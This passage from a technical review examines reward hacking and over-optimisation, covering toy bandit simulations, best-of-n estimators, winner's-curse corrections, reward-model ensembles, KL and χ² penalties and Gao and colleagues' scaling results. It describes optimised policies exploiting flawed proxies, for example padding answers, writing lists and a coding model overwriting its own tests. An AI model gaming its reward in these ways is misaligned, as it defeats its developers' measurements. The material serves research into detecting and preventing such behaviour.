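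Using the same seeds for every setting makes comparisons more precise. *Temporal-Causal Inference for Reinforcement Learning via Automata Learning* (2026) runs all variants of an algorithm on the same 50 seeds, and each comparison averages the 50 differences between runs with the same seed. In the toy with p = 0.001 and n = 16, comparing selection by proxy with selection by true reward on the same draws takes about a quarter as many runs as using separate draws, because both methods pick the same answer unless an exploit appears. The paper also gives an interval for events that never happen, which shows that a behaviour absent from all 50 runs could still have a probability as high as 7.1%.

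### Estimating best-of-n from one pool

Simulating best-of-1,000 directly takes a thousand answers for a single result, and the method doesn't reuse them for other values of n. *WebGPT* (Nakano and colleagues, 2021), a paper about a language model that answers questions by browsing the web, gives a more efficient estimator. It starts with a pool of N answers. For each n up to N, it takes every possible group of n answers from the pool, picks the answer with the highest proxy reward in each group, and averages the true rewards of those picks. Every group is a fair sample of n answers, so the estimate is unbiased, meaning that its average over many pools is correct.

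Nobody has to list the groups. Sort the pool from lowest to highest proxy reward. The answer in position i wins a group if the other n − 1 members all come from the i − 1 answers below it. With V(i) for its true reward and C(a, b) for the number of ways to choose b things from a, the estimate is

Σ V(i) × C(i − 1, n − 1) / C(N, n)

with i running from n to N.

Suppose a pool of four answers, in order of increasing proxy reward, has true rewards of 0, 1, 3 and 0. Of the six possible pairs, the second answer wins one, the third wins two and the fourth wins three, so the estimated true reward for best-of-2 is (1 × 1 + 2 × 3 + 3 × 0)/6 = 1.17. The estimates for n = 1, 3 and 4 are 1, 0.75 and 0, so four answers are enough to produce a complete curve that rises and then falls.

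The curve's estimate at n = N depends on a single answer, and neighbouring points share most of their answers, so the curve looks smooth even when it is wrong. In the rare-exploit toy with p = 0.001, a pool of 1,000 has a 37% chance of containing no exploit, in which case the curve rises to about 3.2. Otherwise it ends at exactly −2. The correct value is −0.07. It is better to draw many pools, each several times larger than the largest n of interest, and use the variation between pools for the error bars.

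*Expected Validation Performance and Estimation of a Random Variable's Maximum* (2021) compares three estimators of an expected maximum and finds that a biased one has lower mean squared error than the unbiased one because its variance is lower. Some bias is therefore worth accepting with a single pool of samples. A notebook simulation can average over many pools, which reduces the variance but not the bias, so the unbiased estimator suits it better.

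Nakano and colleagues had no true reward, so they scored the winners with a second reward model trained on separate data. Its predictions matched human preferences well up to n = 64. They expected the second model to be too optimistic for large enough n, because selection would eventually exploit its errors too. A toy simulation avoids this problem because it can score the winners with the true reward.

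### Why the highest point overstates the peak

The highest point of a simulated curve is high partly because of luck, so reporting it as the peak overestimates the peak's height. Statisticians call this overestimate the winner's curse. *A Flexible Defense Against the Winner's Curse* (Zrnic and Fithian, 2024) points out that it also invalidates the usual error bars for the winner, which here is the highest point.

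*Valuing Winners* (2026) derives an average overstatement of √((σ₁² + σ₂²)/2π) for the higher of two points with the same true value and independent normal errors, where σ₁ and σ₂ are the standard errors. If both are 0.1, the higher point is 0.056 too high on average. With 20 such points, the highest is 0.19 too high on average. A flat curve would appear to fall by that amount between its highest point and its last, and a careless reader would report over-optimisation.

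This is regressional Goodhart in the analysis itself. The measured average is a proxy for the real one, and the reader selects the best of 20. When the real values also differ, *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) gives the overstatement, apart from any error the points have in common, as

noise's share of the variance × standard deviation of the measured values × m(K)

for the best of K candidates. Suppose an author tries ten versions of a remedy and the measured true rewards have a standard deviation of 0.2, half of whose variance is noise. The winner's result is then too high by 0.5 × 0.2 × 1.54, or about 0.15.

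The simplest correction is to choose n with one set of seeds and measure the true reward at that n with new seeds. Using the same random draws across the whole sweep also helps. Viakhirev, Borodin and Mkrtchian (2026), in *Sharp Bounds on the Winner's Bias under Independent and Nonnegatively Correlated Noise*, find that, for a fixed number of test items, scoring all candidates on the same items overestimates the winner's score much less than giving each candidate its own. When candidates share items, their errors tend to rise and fall together, which changes the ranking less.

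Rerunning the simulation with new seeds corrects the estimate of the peak's height but does little to identify the n at which it occurs. In the toy with p = 0.001, the true reward stays within 0.05 of its maximum from n = 50 to n = 125, so reporting a range of n is more accurate than reporting a single value.

### Two plots and two controls

Plotting both rewards against KL divergence puts different optimisers on the same axis, since 100 draws and 100 gradient steps aren't comparable amounts of optimisation. A second plot, of true reward against proxy reward, shows how much the true reward changes with each point of proxy reward. In the toy with p = 0.001, the true reward gains about 0.9 points per point of proxy reward up to n = 16, but only a third of a point from there to the peak. This plot therefore shows the reward hacking well before the true reward falls. It also shows the proxy reward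 at which the true reward peaks, which is where someone who could see only the proxy should have stopped.

The gap between the two curves grows even without exploits when the error is independent and Gaussian, so its size doesn't show how many exploits occurred. EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* describes a similar problem in real training runs, where many of the apparent hacks were genuine attempts with bugs that the weaker test missed. A notebook can avoid the ambiguity by plotting the exploit's share of the output directly.

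**Optimising the true reward** with the same optimiser and seeds is a control that shows what a perfect proxy would achieve. Oakland University's interactive *Reward Hacking Demo* includes this curve as "Oracle true quality". In the toy with p = 0.001, the control reaches 2.51 at n = 100, while optimising the proxy gives 2.08. The imperfect proxy therefore already leaves the true reward 0.43 points lower, although its curve has barely started to fall. If the control falls too, something other than the proxy is responsible, perhaps a bug or too large a learning rate. Experiments on real models can include an equivalent control. *Steering RL Training*, which gives a coding model a way to overwrite its own tests, includes a baseline run without that loophole.

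**Shuffling the error** tests whether it matters which answers have the errors. The experimenter calculates the proxy error of every sampled answer, reassigns the errors at random and repeats the run. In the toy, the exploit's error of 12 goes to a random answer, whose true reward averages about zero. With p = 0.001, shuffling raises the true reward at n = 1,000 from −0.07 to 1.37. The true reward falls to about 0.9 near n = 2,500, then rises again because best-of-n can choose among several answers with the same error. So a large error on random answers is enough to produce a decline, but the fall towards −2 happens only because the error belongs to a bad answer.

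### A lesson with the divergence written in

*Reward Hacking & Goodhart*, a lesson in an online course, shows what happens without these checks. In its short script, helpfulness peaks at a moderate answer length and the proxy is raw length. Learners run the script and confirm that the length that maximises the proxy differs from the most helpful one.

This result is inevitable because raw length has no maximum, so the longest reply the script allows always gets the highest proxy score. Under the earlier formula, a reply of L hundred words has a true reward of 2L − L². The reply with the highest proxy score therefore has a true reward of −3 if the script allows up to 300 words, and −15 if it allows 500. The size of the failure depends on that limit, and the script contains no reference policy or training to explain how a model would come to write such long replies.

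The lesson has learners change the functions and predict the result before rerunning the script, which is very good practice. One suggested change adds a small honesty bonus to the proxy. If honesty doesn't depend on length, learners can easily predict that the result won't change.

The script would be more informative if it specified only the true reward and learned the proxy from data. Suppose the data contains replies spread evenly from zero to 100a words, and the proxy is the best-fitting straight line. Its slope is 2 − a. The learned proxy therefore gives longer replies higher scores whenever the data stops short of 200 words, even if much of the data lies beyond the true peak at 100. With data up to 250 words, it scores the shortest reply highest. The divergence now results from the data and the choice of a straight line, and someone learning from the script could predict it incorrectly.

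### A lesson whose simulation cannot collapse

*Reward Hacking and Goodhart's Law*, a lesson from the free open-source course AI Engineering from Scratch, makes the opposite mistake. Rohit Ghumare maintains the course, and its *About this project* page says that people write the lessons with AI assistance and a human reviews them against primary sources.

In the lesson's simulation, an answer is a list of features and the true reward is a linear function of them. The proxy is a linear function fitted to a finite sample of noisy true rewards. The policy draws features from a Gaussian distribution, and training moves its mean to raise the proxy reward, under a KL penalty. Learners should then see a gap open between the two rewards at "exactly the KL distance" that Gao and colleagues predict in their study of real reward models. The first exercise is to reproduce a true reward that peaks and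 then collapses, as in the curves Lambert summarises from the same study.

A simulation with this design cannot produce such a peak. Write the true reward as w·x and the proxy reward as v·x, where x is the list of features and w and v are the two reward vectors. Let every feature have a variance of 1, let the mean start at zero, and call its current position μ. The KL divergence from the starting policy is

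K = |μ|² / 2

so the mean has moved a distance of √(2K). The gradient of the proxy reward always points along v, and the penalty pulls straight back towards zero. The mean therefore moves along v in a straight line. With θ for the angle between w and v, the average rewards are

proxy reward = |v| × √(2K)

true reward = |w| × cos θ × √(2K)

If the cosine is positive, the true reward rises for as long as the policy keeps moving away from its starting point. If the cosine is negative, the true reward falls from the first step, so the curve doesn't rise and then fall in either case.

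For example, let the true reward be 2x₁ − x₂ and the proxy 2x₁ + x₂. Both coefficient vectors have length √5, and the cosine of the angle between them is 3/5. At 2 nats, the proxy reward is 4.47 and the true reward is 2.68. At 8 nats, both have doubled. The gap between the two rewards grows steadily from the start.

More data doesn't create a peak either. With ten features, a true reward vector of length 1 and label noise with a standard deviation of 3, fitting the proxy on 100, 300 and 1,000 samples gives typical cosines of about 0.73, 0.88 and 0.96. The true reward rises faster with more data, and all three curves keep rising. Another exercise is to fit the curve αd − βd² to the simulated true reward, where d is the square root of the KL divergence and the correct answer is β = 0.

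The lesson also suggests replacing the Gaussian noise with heavy-tailed noise. This makes the fit worse, but the proxy is still linear, so its error on a new answer is (v − w)·x, which is normally distributed because the features are. Heavy-tailed noise in the labels therefore doesn't produce heavy-tailed error in the proxy, and the exercise doesn't test the result about KL penalties that it is meant to illustrate.

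Linear rewards can produce a peak in the true reward if a limit on the policy bends its path, as Karwowski and colleagues explain. Adding one such limit to the example is enough. If the mean of x₁ cannot exceed 1, the policy's mean moves along v until it reaches (1, 0.5), where the true reward is 1.5. After that, only increasing x₂ can raise the proxy reward, and this lowers the true reward to 0 at (1, 2) and to −1 at (1, 3). A collapse in the version without a limit suggests a bug, or noise in a single run.

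### Wording the claim

A supportable claim states the setting, the optimiser, the length of the run and which numbers the author chose. The post *A gated Wordle testbed for hacking-vs-benign attribution from logs* does part of this in its opening lines, which describe a "single-seed exploratory study" and name the small language model involved. The table qualifies claims about the three-answer bandit in the same way.

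| Overclaim | Claim that the evidence supports |
|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning on a flawed reward looks safe at first and then collapses. | In a three-answer bandit where we gave the exploit the highest proxy reward, exact policy gradient without a KL penalty raised the true reward to 0.99 and later lowered it below zero. |
| The collapse comes after about 14,000 steps. | The collapse came after about 14,000 steps when we set the exploit's starting probability to 0.001. At 0.0001, we calculate that it would take about 1.5 million. |
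| Best-of-n is safer than a KL penalty. | When the exploit's proxy reward was 2, best-of-n reached a true reward of 0.91 and exact tilting never exceeded 0.49. When it was 1.1, tilting reached 0.95. |

Adding "in a toy model" to the overclaims would not repair them, since the one about best-of-n is wrong even about the bandit.

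## Trying out remedies in a toy model

Remedies for reward hacking tend to look better in a toy model than in real training. Whoever builds a toy model knows which answers are exploits and why the proxy overrates them, and can easily build some of that knowledge into the remedy without noticing. Developers of language models rarely have this knowledge, since if they understood an error in the proxy they could correct it directly.

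### Three remedies in one formula

The browser demo from Oakland University searches N candidate responses for the one with the highest score, where

score = (1 − α) × proxy + α × verified − λ × shift penalty

The proxy overvalues verbosity, flattery and certain exploitative patterns. True quality rises with correctness and falls with sycophancy and those same patterns. Visitors can raise α, raise λ, or replace the proxy with the lower of two proxy scores. The replies from the first section (short, explained and padded, with proxy rewards of 1, 2 and 3) show what information each remedy requires.

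**The verified term** adds a check that the proxy cannot distort. If the check is 1 for a correct reply and 0 for a wrong one, the explained reply scores 2 − α and the padded one 3 − 3α, so the explained reply scores higher once α exceeds 0.5. A correct reply full of flattery, with a proxy reward of 3 and a low true reward, scores 3 − 2α. It beats the explained reply at every α below 1 and ties with it at 1. The check removes only the failure it tests for, and the notebook's author chose both the failure and the check.

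**The shift penalty** stands in for a KL penalty. One simple version subtracts λ times the negative logarithm of a reply's reference probability from its score. The padded reply has a reference probability of 2% and the explained reply 28%, so their penalties are 3.91λ and 1.27λ. The explained reply wins when λ is between 0.38 and 1.09, and the short reply wins above that range. If the two probabilities were swapped, the padded reply would beat the explained one at every λ. The remedy therefore depends on the exploit starting out rarer than the good answer, and the author invents those starting probabilities too.

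Taking **the minimum of two proxies** helps if at least one of them gives the exploit a low score. In one example, the second proxy agrees with the first on every reply except the padded one. If it gives the padded reply 1, the explained reply wins. If it gives the padded reply 2.5, perhaps because it also rewards length, the padded reply still wins.

The demo, described on its page as "a stylized demo, not a real reward model", illustrates the remedies well. It can't show how often a real check, penalty or second model contains the missing information.

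### Averaging several proxies

An ensemble is a set of reward models whose scores are combined into one. Suppose there are k proxies, each with an error variance of 1, and the errors of any two have a correlation of r. Each error then behaves like the sum of a shared part with variance r and a separate part with variance 1 − r. Averaging leaves the shared part alone and divides the variance of the separate part by k, so the remaining variance is

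r + (1 − r)/k

If the true reward also has a variance of 1 and everything is normally distributed, best-of-16 gives a true reward of 1.77/√(1 + remaining variance).

| Proxies | Correlation of errors | Remaining variance | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | – | 1 | 1.25 |
| 5 | 0 | 0.20 | 1.61 |
| 5 | 0.8 | 0.84 | 1.30 |
| Unlimited | 0.8 | 0.80 | 1.32 |
| Perfect proxy | – | 0 | 1.77 |

Five proxies with independent errors close 70% of the gap between one proxy and a perfect one. If the errors have a correlation of 0.8, five proxies close only 10% of the gap, and adding more barely helps. Generating each proxy's error with a separate call to the random number generator in a notebook sets this correlation to zero.

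Independent Gaussian error never makes the true reward fall, so this calculation doesn't show whether an ensemble prevents a collapse. The rare exploit from the previous section, with a proxy reward of 10 and a true reward of −2, can test this. If one proxy in five gives the exploit 10 and the others score it correctly, its average score is 0.4 and its minimum is −2. Ordinary answers easily score higher than both. If all five proxies give it 10, the average and the minimum are both 10, and the ensemble offers no protection.

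The minimum protects better than the average against one badly fooled proxy, but it is a noisier guide to ordinary answers. If the fooled proxy gave the exploit 58 instead of 10, the average would be back at 10, while the minimum would still be −2. With five independent errors, however, the minimum has an error variance of about 0.45, compared with 0.20 for the average, and best-of-16 using the minimum reaches a true reward of only about 1.5.

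### What ensembles did with real reward models

Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, tested ensembles on a 1.4-billion-parameter language model. A 7-billion-parameter gold reward model labelled pairs of answers, and in some runs the researchers flipped 25% of the labels to imitate disagreement between people. They trained five small reward models on the same data, varying only the random seed, which changed the starting values of the final layer and the order of the data.

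They combined the five scores by taking the average, the minimum, or the average minus a multiple of the variance. With reward models of 44 million parameters and best-of-n up to n = 12,500, all three methods raised the final gold score above that of a typical single model, by about 30% with clean labels and 75% with noisy ones. The minimum and the variance penalty showed no over-optimisation, but the plain average did when the labels were noisy.

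Under PPO, the two cautious rules reduced over-optimisation but didn't eliminate it. Adding a small KL penalty of 0.01 eliminated it with no notable loss of performance, whereas training with a single reward model required a penalty of 0.2, which greatly reduced performance. For their main comparison, Coste and his co-authors picked each method's KL penalty by its final gold score, which a developer without a gold model couldn't do.

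Their design also left out human bias in the labels, a source of error that all five proxies would have shared, because the gold model both supplied the labels and judged the results. In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) used real preference data for two of their three tasks. They pretrained five models from scratch at each of three sizes, then fine-tuned each one five times, which gave 25 reward models per task and size. This let them compare ensembles whose members shared their pretraining with ensembles whose members did not.

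All 25 models had similar accuracy on ordinary test data, but they scored optimised answers differently. When choosing the best of 16 candidates on the two preference tasks, two models with different pretraining chose differently more than half the time. When the largest of these reward models selected summaries of Reddit posts, a single model's choices beat the unoptimised policy's summaries 85.3% of the time, as judged by a still larger reward model. An ensemble with shared pretraining reached 87.3%, and one with separate pretraining reached 90%. The variance formula predicts this order if shared pretraining makes errors more correlated. Taking the minimum score did worse than the other rules overall, though it did slightly better than taking the average for smaller models on the summaries.

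Reinforcement learning moved the policy much further than best-of-n did, and the judge's score then sometimes fell while the training objective rose. This happened most often with single models and least often with separately pretrained ensembles. Eisenstein and his co-authors also found exploits that every ensemble member rewarded:

- A chat assistant wrote about half its answers as lists, although only about 8% of the preferred answers in the data were lists, and the same share of the rejected ones.
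- Summaries doubled in length and copied more from the original post.
- Summaries trained for factual consistency became shorter and left out numbers.

Ensemble members may disagree usefully near the boundary between good and bad answers in the training data, but far from it they can all extrapolate in the same wrong direction. When they do, subtracting a penalty for disagreement has no effect, because the members agree.

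Later results are also mixed. *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) replaced three separate models with one network with three output layers, which needs far fewer computing resources. With a proxy of 1.3 billion parameters and a gold model of 6.7 billion, this reduced the over-optimisation seen under ordinary PPO. In *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026) included an ensemble as a baseline for a language model and found only a limited gain in true reward over the reference policy.

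### Penalising distance from the reference policy

Another remedy leaves the proxy unchanged and keeps the policy to states and actions where the proxy is reliable. *Correlated Proxies* formalises this by requiring a proxy to have a positive correlation r with the true reward over the states and actions that the reference policy visits. Elsewhere the two can differ by any amount. In a traffic simulator, for example, average speed is a good proxy for short journey times under normal driving, but an optimised policy raised it by having autonomous cars block the motorway's on-ramps, which human drivers hardly ever do.

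The paper proves a lower bound on the gain in true reward. It measures distance with the χ² divergence, which for a bandit is the sum of π(y)²/π_ref(y) over all answers, minus 1. With each gain divided by that reward's standard deviation under the reference policy,

true gain ≥ (1/r) × ( proxy gain − √((1 − r²) × χ²) )

In the three-reply example, r is 0.64 and the standard deviations are 0.51 for the proxy reward and 0.48 for the true reward. The next table converts the results back to points of reward.

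| Round | Proxy gain | χ² | Guaranteed true gain | Actual true gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.15 | 0.07 | 0.12 |
| 3 | 0.63 | 1.74 | 0.18 | 0.23 |
| 4 | 0.82 | 3.40 | 0.14 | 0.16 |
| 6 | 1.10 | 9.68 | −0.17 | −0.16 |

Stopping at the round with the highest guarantee means stopping at round 3, where the true reward peaks. This result depends on having calculated r from the true reward. A designer who believed that r was 0.9 would stop at round 5, expecting a gain of at least 0.45 points, but would gain only 0.02.

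The paper recommends the χ² divergence over KL because it penalises rare answers much more heavily. In the three-answer bandit, the tilted policy of strength 5, which mostly gives the exploit, has a KL divergence of 4.2 nats from the reference policy but a χ² divergence of about 340.

The paper also argues for penalising changes in the states a policy visits, as well as changes in its actions, because small changes in behaviour can add up over many steps. Suppose a robot takes 100 steps and has a 0.1% chance at each one of falling into a pit it can't leave. It ends up in the pit 9.5% of the time. If a new policy raises the chance per step to 2%, the KL divergence between the two action distributions is only 0.04 nats per step, but the robot ends up in the pit 87% of the time. A penalty on visited states depends directly on this difference.

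The paper compared penalties in four multi-step environments. In one, the policy managed a simulated pandemic. In another, it gave insulin to simulated patients under a proxy that emphasised the cost of the insulin. The values below are median true rewards at the best penalty strength.

| Environment | Reference policy | No penalty | KL on actions | χ² on states and actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
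| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.4 | −1.33 | −1.15 |
| Pandemic | −12.26 | −29.6 | −12.20 | −11.17 |
| Glucose (thousands) | −72.6 | −599 | −73.4 | −47.6 |
| Tomato gridworld | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 9.17 |

The χ² penalty on states and actions beat the KL penalty on actions every time, and it led to a large improvement for glucose, where the KL penalty led to none. However, the experimenters used the true reward to choose the best penalty strength. They also report that the χ² penalty worked over a wider range of strengths, which matters more to someone who has to guess the strength without access to the true reward.

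A bandit can't test the argument about states, because with only one step, penalising states is the same as penalising actions. The same is true of a chatbot if a whole reply counts as one action. The paper's language-model experiment could therefore only compare χ² with KL, which gave true rewards of 16.94 and 16.81, against 16.37 for the reference policy. The standard deviation between seeds was 0.27 for KL, so the difference of 0.13 is weak evidence for χ². Studying agents that act over many steps requires at least a small gridworld.

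### Training against every correlated proxy

Liu and his co-authors start from the same definition but train the policy for the worst case. They consider every possible true reward that has correlation r with the proxy under the reference policy, and maximise the lowest gain that any of them would give. Each candidate is r times the standardised proxy plus √(1 − r²) times some other standardised function that is uncorrelated with the proxy. Choosing the most damaging function gives

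worst-case true gain = r × proxy gain − √(1 − r²) × √(χ² − (proxy gain)²)

again in standard deviations. This is a tighter bound than the one in *Correlated Proxies*. For the three replies it equals the actual gain in every round, because only two true rewards have the right correlation with the proxy and the actual one is the worse. If the designer wrongly sets r to 0.9, the new bound is highest at round 4, where the true reward is 1.42. The older bound's choice, round 5, gives 1.28. So the new method reduces the damage from a wrong r in this example, but doesn't remove it.

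Liu and colleagues tested their method in the four environments above and on a language model. The method achieved better worst-case rewards than the one from *Correlated Proxies* and stayed competitive on the true reward. The worst-case result is not very surprising, since the method maximises worst-case reward.

To choose r without the true reward, they try several values and keep the one whose policy has the best worst-case reward. That value may not match the real correlation, and they acknowledge that it is then unclear which worst case is meaningful. The chosen values ranged from 0.3 for traffic to 0.9 for glucose.

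One variant assumes that the true reward is a weighted sum of known features. It did best when the experimenters drew the worst-case rewards from the features in the proxy. Some features of the real objective were absent from training, such as political cost in the pandemic simulator. When the experimenters used the real objective's features instead, the variant did worse, while the general method's performance barely changed. The assumption helps when the designer has listed the right features, but a proxy usually fails because the designer has left out features that matter.

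### Discounting uncertain rewards

Singha (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking*, reduces an action's value when the estimates behind it are uncertain. The agent picks the action with the highest

average value / (1 + λ × (α × model disagreement + β × annotator disagreement))

Model disagreement is the standard deviation across several learned estimates of the action's value, and annotator disagreement is the standard deviation across the rewards that several people would assign. The padded reply has a proxy reward of 3. If λ is 5 and nobody disagrees about the explained reply, a weighted disagreement of just over 0.1 about the padded reply is enough to bring its reward below the explained reply's 2. If there is no disagreement about the padded reply either, its reward stays at 3.

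The main tests used gridworlds from 6×6 to 10×10 cells, with trap cells that gave the agent a reward but lowered its score on the true objective. In the largest grid, a standard learning algorithm visited traps about 4,290 times in its last 100 episodes, while the new method visited them 274 times, a reduction of 93.6%.

Singha simulated the annotators, writing one to be stable, one to rate the traps as mildly attractive, and one to give highly variable rewards in the traps. Annotator disagreement marked the traps because Singha had put it there. The comparison algorithms did not receive this signal.

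In an ablation on a smaller grid, trap visits fell from 16.2 to 9 with annotator disagreement alone, to 4 with model disagreement alone, and to about zero with both. Most of the reduction was therefore possible without the annotators' hint, which is encouraging. The reported improvement in alignment is less certain. Singha defines the alignment gap as the difference between observed and true return and reports it as 3.2, but the returns listed beside it, 9.1 and −4.0, differ by 13.1. On those numbers, the gap shrank from the baseline's 77.6 by 83%, not the 95.9% claimed.

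Singha also used two simulated walking robots, Hopper-v4 and Walker2d-v4. For these, Singha judged good behaviour against a reference return, 110 for Walker2d-v4, and treated much higher returns as signs of exploitation. A policy that stays near 110 then looks aligned, even if it has simply learned less.

These experiments support using disagreement as a warning in small environments where disagreement marks the exploit. They included no language models, so they can't show how often disagreement marks exploits of learned reward models. It didn't mark the lists and long summaries that Eisenstein and his co-authors found.

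### Three questions for any toy remedy

One test of a remedy is whether it works when its designer doesn't know the proxy's flaw. One person can fix the remedy and all its settings before another writes the proxy's error. Someone working alone can tune the remedy on one kind of error, such as a length bias, and test it on others, such as a rare exploit or a neglected attribute. Tuning should use no more true rewards than the number of human judgements a developer could afford, and only for answers the developer would actually have.

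A toy study of an ensemble should vary the correlation between the proxies' errors from 0 to 1 and report results across the whole range. Rare exploits need a separate setting, because a correlation calculated on ordinary answers hardly reflects them. Suppose the ensemble averages five proxies and the reference policy produces an exploit with probability 0.001. If 90% of exploits fool only one proxy and the other 10% fool all five, averaging makes the first group harmless but leaves the shared exploits, which have probability 0.0001. At n = 1,000, the true reward rises from −0.07 with a single proxy to 2.74 with the ensemble.

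**Does it work when the optimiser is stronger?** That same ensemble gives a true reward of only about 0.15 at n = 10,000, and the reward keeps falling towards −2 as n grows. Moving the peak from about n = 80 to about n = 600 is useful, but a sweep that stopped at n = 1,000 would make the problem look solved. Similarly, in the experiments with real reward models, ensembles that held up under best-of-n were still over-optimised under reinforcement learning. A sensible test would at least continue well past the point where the unprotected run collapses and try a second kind of optimiser.

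A remedy that always returned the reference policy would pass all three tests, so the author also has to report how much true reward the remedy gains and compare that with the gain from stopping early. Running the remedy on a perfect proxy shows how much true reward is lost when there is no reward hacking to prevent. If the padded reply were the best one, with a true reward of 3, applying the shift penalty with λ at 0.5 would still select the explained reply and lose one point of true reward.

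## Testing predictions with a reward model in place of the human judge

The first step beyond the notebook is to use real language models and reward models while keeping a true reward that can be measured. Gao and colleagues did this by replacing human judges with a gold reward model. They used it to label pairs of answers, trained a smaller proxy reward model on those labels, and then optimised answers to score higher on the proxy. They also scored the optimised answers with the gold model, often enough to fit a curve to its scores.

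The gold model is usually much larger than the proxy. Coste and colleagues explain that this imitates the real situation, in which human preferences are too complex for a finite network to capture. Although the true reward is still a stand-in for those preferences, the proxy error now comes from real training rather than being written by hand, which removes one arbitrary choice from the notebook.

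### The founding experiment

Gao's team used the setting of InstructGPT, OpenAI's 2022 project to make its GPT-3 language models follow instructions. The policy had 1.2 billion parameters in most runs and 6 billion in a few. The gold model had 6 billion, and the proxies ranged from 3 million to 3 billion. The team generated 100,000 labelled comparisons and set aside 10% to check the proxies. They always labelled the answer with the higher gold score as the better one, so the labels contained no noise. They then shifted the scores so that the reference policy averaged zero, and scaled the gold scores to a variance of 1.

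They optimised each proxy with best-of-n and with PPO, the reinforcement learning method introduced earlier, using no KL penalty in most PPO runs. Under both methods the gold score rose and then fell. With d for the square root of the KL divergence, two formulas fitted the curves well:

best-of-n: R(d) = d × (α − β d)

PPO: R(d) = d × (α − β ln d)

The coefficients α and β differ between methods and can change with the proxy. The gold score peaks where its slope is zero. For best-of-n, the slope is α − 2βd, so the peak is at d = α/(2β) and its height is α²/(4β). (α/(2β) is the peak's position, although one of the paper's captions gives it as the maximum gold score.) For PPO, the slope is α − β ln d − β, so the peak is at d = exp(α/β − 1) and its height is β exp(α/β − 1). The coefficients below are made up to show the arithmetic.

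| | Best-of-n, α = 1, β = 0.2 | PPO, α = 1, β = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| d at the peak | 2.5 | 2.72 |
| KL at the peak (nats) | 6.25 | 7.39 |
| Gold score at the peak | 1.25 | 1.36 |
| KL where the gold score returns to zero (nats) | 25 | 54.6 |

Whatever the coefficients, the best-of-n curve returns to zero at four times the KL divergence at its peak, and the PPO curve returns to zero at e² (about 7.4) times the KL divergence at its peak.

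The strongest evidence for the best-of-n formula is a prediction made in advance. Gao's team chose the formula after seeing results only up to n = 1,000, then ran the experiment up to n = 60,000, and the formula held. This 60-fold increase in n raises d by only 30%, from 2.43 to 3.16. The test therefore supports the formula a little way beyond the original data but provides little evidence about much stronger optimisation.

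The PPO formula has weaker support. The team checked it by fitting the low-KL part of existing runs and extrapolating to the rest. It also can't be right near the start, where its slope is infinite. They tried alternatives with a finite slope, but these either extrapolated worse or needed another parameter.

There is now a theorem about the start of the curve for exact tilting, the idealised optimum under a KL penalty. Choi, Nam and Lee (2026), in *Predicting Human-Gain Curves under Local Proxy Optimization from Repeated Ratings*, prove that for a small KL divergence K, the true reward changes by about

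A × √K + B × K

Since √K is d, this has the same form as the best-of-n curve, where α is A and β is −B. A is √2 times the correlation between the two rewards times the standard deviation of the true reward. If the correlation is 0.6 and the standard deviation is 1, A is 0.85, and the first term predicts a gain of 0.27 at 0.1 nats.

Choi and colleagues estimate A and B from repeated human ratings of the same items, so they don't need a gold model. But they tested the predictions only up to 0.1 nats, and in a small experiment with actual training, the gain was about half of what tilting would give. The theorem accounts only for the rise, and they warn that a negative B means the gains are slowing, not that a collapse is coming.

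### What changed the curve and what didn't

PPO needed far more KL divergence than best-of-n to produce the same rise in the gold score, and the same later fall. The divergence of best-of-n grows roughly with the logarithm of n, while PPO's grew roughly with the square of the number of training steps. Gao and colleagues conclude that KL divergence is a poor way to compare the amount of optimisation between methods. When they plotted the gold score against the proxy score instead, the two methods looked much more alike. PPO had a larger gap between the two scores at first, but its gold score peaked higher.

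The three-answer bandit gives the same order, with best-of-n peaking at 0.91 and ordinary policy gradient at 0.99. Exact tilting peaks at only 0.49 in the same bandit, so anyone who used it as a stand-in for PPO would have predicted the wrong order.

Adding a KL penalty made no measurable difference to the gold score at a given KL divergence. It only stopped the policy earlier on the same curve, as early stopping would. But it did raise the proxy score at a given KL divergence, which widened the gap between the two scores. Gao's team warn that this result could be particularly sensitive to the training settings.

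**The size of the policy** had surprisingly little effect in this comparison of two sizes. The 6-billion-parameter policy started with a higher gold score and gained less from optimisation, but it peaked at almost the same KL divergence as the smaller one, and its proxy score exceeded its gold score by almost the same amount. Size mattered more in a recent experiment with four sizes. Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, trained policies to write stories, using reward models that read two stories and name the better one. A 32-billion-parameter judge supplied the gold verdicts. When the proxy reasoned in writing before its verdict, the policies with 0.6 and 1.7 billion parameters peaked near the end of about 460 steps, the 4-billion one around step 320 and the 8-billion one around step 130.

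Those peaks are measured in training steps, not KL divergence, so both results can be true. A larger policy may follow a similar curve in fewer steps. For a developer who trains for a fixed number of steps, though, the larger policy over-optimises first.

In Gao's experiment, β fell smoothly as the proxy reward model grew, while for PPO a single value of α fitted every proxy size. More data also helped, but only above about 2,000 comparisons. Below that, proxies of every size did barely better than chance. Training on the same 2,000 comparisons four times made no difference, whereas training on 8,000 different comparisons helped substantially.

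The team suspected that two proxies with equal error on held-out comparisons would be equally robust to optimisation, and found weak evidence for this. Raychev and colleagues compared a judge saved after 250 training steps, which agreed with the gold labels 79.2% of the time, with a later version of the same judge, which agreed 82.3% of the time. Training against the earlier version produced a better policy, as measured by the gold judge, which is a counterexample to the broader idea that a more accurate judge is better to train against.

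The PPO formula also gives a prediction about collecting fresh labels during training. Suppose a developer splits a total distance d into k equal rounds and trains a new proxy before each. If α and β stay the same and the distances add up, the final gold score is higher by

β × d × ln k

With the made-up PPO coefficients and d = 2.72, four rounds would raise the gold score from 1.36 to 3.24. The formula also implies that enough rounds would raise the score without limit, because of its impossible slope at the origin. Gao and colleagues accept that the result can hold only up to some number of rounds, and leave testing it to future work.

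### Ruling out a mechanism by its curve

The paper's best use of a toy model is the earlier argument that independent Gaussian noise can slow the rise of the true reward but never reverse it. The measured gold score fell, so such noise can't be the whole explanation.

The argument is stronger than the paper claims, because it doesn't require the gold score to be normal, and real gold scores can be skewed. With independent normal error, a higher proxy score always shifts the odds towards the better of any two answers, as it did for the right and wrong replies.

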